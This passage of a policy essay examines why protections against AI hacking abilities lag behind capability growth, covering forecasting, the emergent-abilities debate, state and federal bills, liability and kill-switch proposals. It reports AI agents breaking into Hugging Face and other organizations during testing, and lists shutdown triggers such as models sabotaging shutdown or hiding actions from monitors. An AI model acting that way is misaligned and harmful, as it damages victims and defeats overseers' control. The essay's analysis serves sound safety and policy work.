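- Most duties to protect begin only once someone has measured the ability.
- Protections therefore tend to arrive late.

The delay can be written as

delay = preparation time − head start

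where the head start is how long before the ability appears that preparation begins. If a protection takes six months to prepare and work on it begins five months before the ability appears, it is one month late. If work begins a month after the ability appears, because testing took that long, the head start is −1 and the protection is seven months late. A perfect forecast doesn't help a developer that waits for the test result anyway, and a developer with poor forecasts can still be on time if it always starts early enough.

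### Are sudden abilities an artefact of the measure?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in reply that most of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. In a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring methods, one of which gives credit only for an exactly correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, its scores improved smoothly with model size.

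A hypothetical 32-step attack that ends at the first failed step shows why.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

Measuring progress on the individual steps of an attack gives much more warning than counting completed attacks. Progress on steps is steady, but almost no attacks are completed until the success rate per step passes 90%, when the number jumps suddenly. AISI's range gave some of this warning, since Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average before any model had completed them all.

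Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right that many of the apparent jumps in AI ability come from tests that give no partial credit. That is less reassuring for someone who runs a network, because an exploit that is almost right doesn't give an attacker access either. The danger can therefore jump even if the underlying skill grows smoothly. To forecast the jump, testers have to know which steps an attack needs and how failures at those steps combine, which is hardest for a kind of attack nobody has seen.

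OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, but that some other abilities remained hard to predict. Hacking is similar enough to programming that better forecasts of hacking ability seem possible, at least for familiar tasks such as writing exploits.

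Several groups found that cyber time horizons grew steadily, and the models that beat the trend were still improving at tasks that models could already partly do. This also counts against the idea that abilities appear without warning. But knowing the direction isn't enough to schedule protections. Two doublings take 16 months on AISI's November estimate and a little over 9 months on its February one, so preparation that takes six months could easily start too late. The premise holds if it means that forecasts are less precise than the people preparing protections need, but it is too strong if it means that nobody could foresee these abilities.

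### How long protections take

Developers can apply some protections to their own models quickly. Anthropic could withhold Mythos Preview from the public by not releasing it, and a developer can pause a training run within hours. The claim that protections take too long is therefore wrong about these measures.

It is much more accurate about protections that depend on many organizations. Maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw, and their users may take months more to install the fix. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect almost a year later, in January 2026. On AISI's faster estimate, time horizons grow almost sixfold over the same period. A developer that withholds a model can give others some time to prepare, but only until another developer releases a similar one.

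A law can also delay later ones. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require frontier developers to undergo audits and report incidents. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties in these areas. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who objected to the bill's three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Under AISI's two estimates, time horizons would grow about 23-fold or 200-fold in three years.

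The technology industry wants one national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive, particularly for small companies. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has since proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States would remain free to respond to new AI abilities, but developers would still face differing rules.

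### Acting before the measurement is certain

Developers don't have to wait for a definite result, as OpenAI showed when it strengthened Astra's protections because it could not rule out Critical abilities. Whether such precaution is worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that restricting a harmless model costs C and failing to restrict a dangerous one costs H. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, restriction is worthwhile when

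p × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is 20 times C, this is true whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%, so waiting until the model is probably dangerous would mean waiting far too long.

A developer left to itself will tend to wait longer than this, because it bears much of C through lost sales while other people bear most of H. OpenAI took its precaution under its own policy, and a less cautious competitor could wait for a definite result and still comply with SB 53 if its published framework allowed this. The premise that duties begin only after a measurement is therefore roughly true of the law, though developers can voluntarily do better. The computing-power triggers start some duties earlier, but mostly those to write and publish documents.

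Another objection is that harm can lag behind test scores. If attackers take six months to use a new ability, protections that arrive four months late are still in time. Mosk's finding that early access to Mythos Preview did not lead to a wave of attacks gives this some support. But the delay lasts only while the people with access do not want to attack, and it does not protect against the agents themselves. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing what they could do.

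Early restrictions can also cause harm, as they did to Hugging Face in July. If many more defenders than attackers use a model, a broad restriction mostly affects people doing repairs, and C may be much larger than the developer's lost sales. This is a good reason to give defenders quick exceptions, but a weaker reason to delay protections that don't affect them, such as better security for the model's weights or closer monitoring of tests.

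### Margins, outside tests and reports

Several remedies exist mainly as bills. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 while Trump remains president, and the scope and timing of any new law are uncertain.

The EU code requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin allows for poor predictions. Like an early-warning level, it gives developers less time when progress speeds up, so they need to revise it whenever their forecasts change.

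Outside testing helps address careless or self-interested measurement by developers. It proved useful when AISI's simulation drew attacks from Astra that OpenAI's own test had not. But outside testers face the same technical limits as developers and often have less time. The accord's auditors would assess whether controls "are operating as intended", which is useful but would not establish whether the intended controls are strong enough.

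A minimum standard could also become a target. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety" in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Companies would meet the government's requirements and stop there instead of competing on safety. This seems most likely where a rule specifies a fixed test, since a developer can train for it and neglect the rest.

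Incident reporting can help everyone else prepare sooner, though it can't prevent the first surprise. Anthropic checked its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure. If OpenAI had shared its warnings from May and June, other developers might have checked sooner. State law probably did not require OpenAI to share them, because those incidents caused no injury or large loss. Crowell & Moring describe a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell that would go further, requiring developers to report material incidents such as dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over agents.

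Reporting rules don't help with incidents that the developer hasn't noticed. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the developer knows enough to believe that an incident has occurred, and Anthropic's earliest known break-in went unnoticed for months. California's first public summary of incidents, due in 2027, will be anonymized, so readers may not be able to tell which developer's tests or safeguards failed.

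### Making developers pay

Under liability law, a court decides who should pay for a harm after it happens, so a regulator does not have to foresee the AI ability that caused it. Two bills, Trahan's CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents.

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and reduces the chance of a $1 billion loss by five percentage points. It prevents an expected loss of $50 million, so it is worth buying. But a developer that faced only a $1 million fine for the loss would save just $50,000 in expected fines, so it would not buy the safeguard. If the developer had to pay for the whole loss, it would.

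Liability works this way only if victims can find out who is responsible. If they could do so 30% of the time, the safeguard would save the developer $15 million, less than it costs. In Anthropic's incidents, agents broke into organizations that hadn't noticed, and victims can't sue over a break-in they don't know about. A developer may also argue that it could not have foreseen what its model did. Under a negligence rule, that defence could succeed in exactly the cases where the developer did not anticipate the failure. Making developers pay regardless of fault would remove the defence, but could discourage them from offering powerful models to defenders.

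### Orders to shut a model down

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is meant to limit the damage when prediction and testing have both failed. Developers would have to be able to restrict, slow or completely shut down their models, and the secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident". Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including a model that sabotages a shutdown instruction, a model that conceals its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate to the danger. Developers that violate an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

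These triggers are broader than California's because some require no injury or financial loss. But the bill's coverage may be too narrow, since it would apply only to companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. On that description, it would not have covered the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, though it probably would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part.

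An order also takes time, and the secretary has to know which model to shut down before giving one. The break-in at Hugging Face was over before either company knew whose agents were responsible. An order also wouldn't reach a thief with a stolen copy or someone running an open-weight model at home. The technical requirement may be more useful than the government's power to give orders, because a developer that has built and practised a partial shutdown can use it as soon as its own staff see an alert.

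The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce intervene earlier, before any harm occurred. According to Crowell & Moring, the secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". But judging that a catastrophe is imminent again requires a forecast, probably based largely on the developer's own tests.

### Protecting software whatever the models can do

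People can harden the software that society depends on without predicting which model will become dangerous, or when. Once a flaw is repaired, it can't be exploited by a criminal with a stolen model, a spy with an open-weight model or an agent that has left its sandbox. Hardening also reduces the harm from a mistaken safety test, which none of the rules for developers can do once a model has escaped the developer's control.

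The June executive order told federal officials to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and decide which to fix first. This could reduce the duplicate reports that now exhaust maintainers, but the clearinghouse is voluntary and cannot make anyone install a patch.

Hardening is also the slowest remedy, so it benefits most from starting early. A hospital that needs a year to replace an old system will be exposed for most of that year if it waits for a model to reach a threshold. A wrong forecast matters less here than for restrictions on a model, because the new system is worth having even if the dangerous ability arrives later than expected. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where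 appropriate. Many of these institutions will also need staff who can test and install the repairs.
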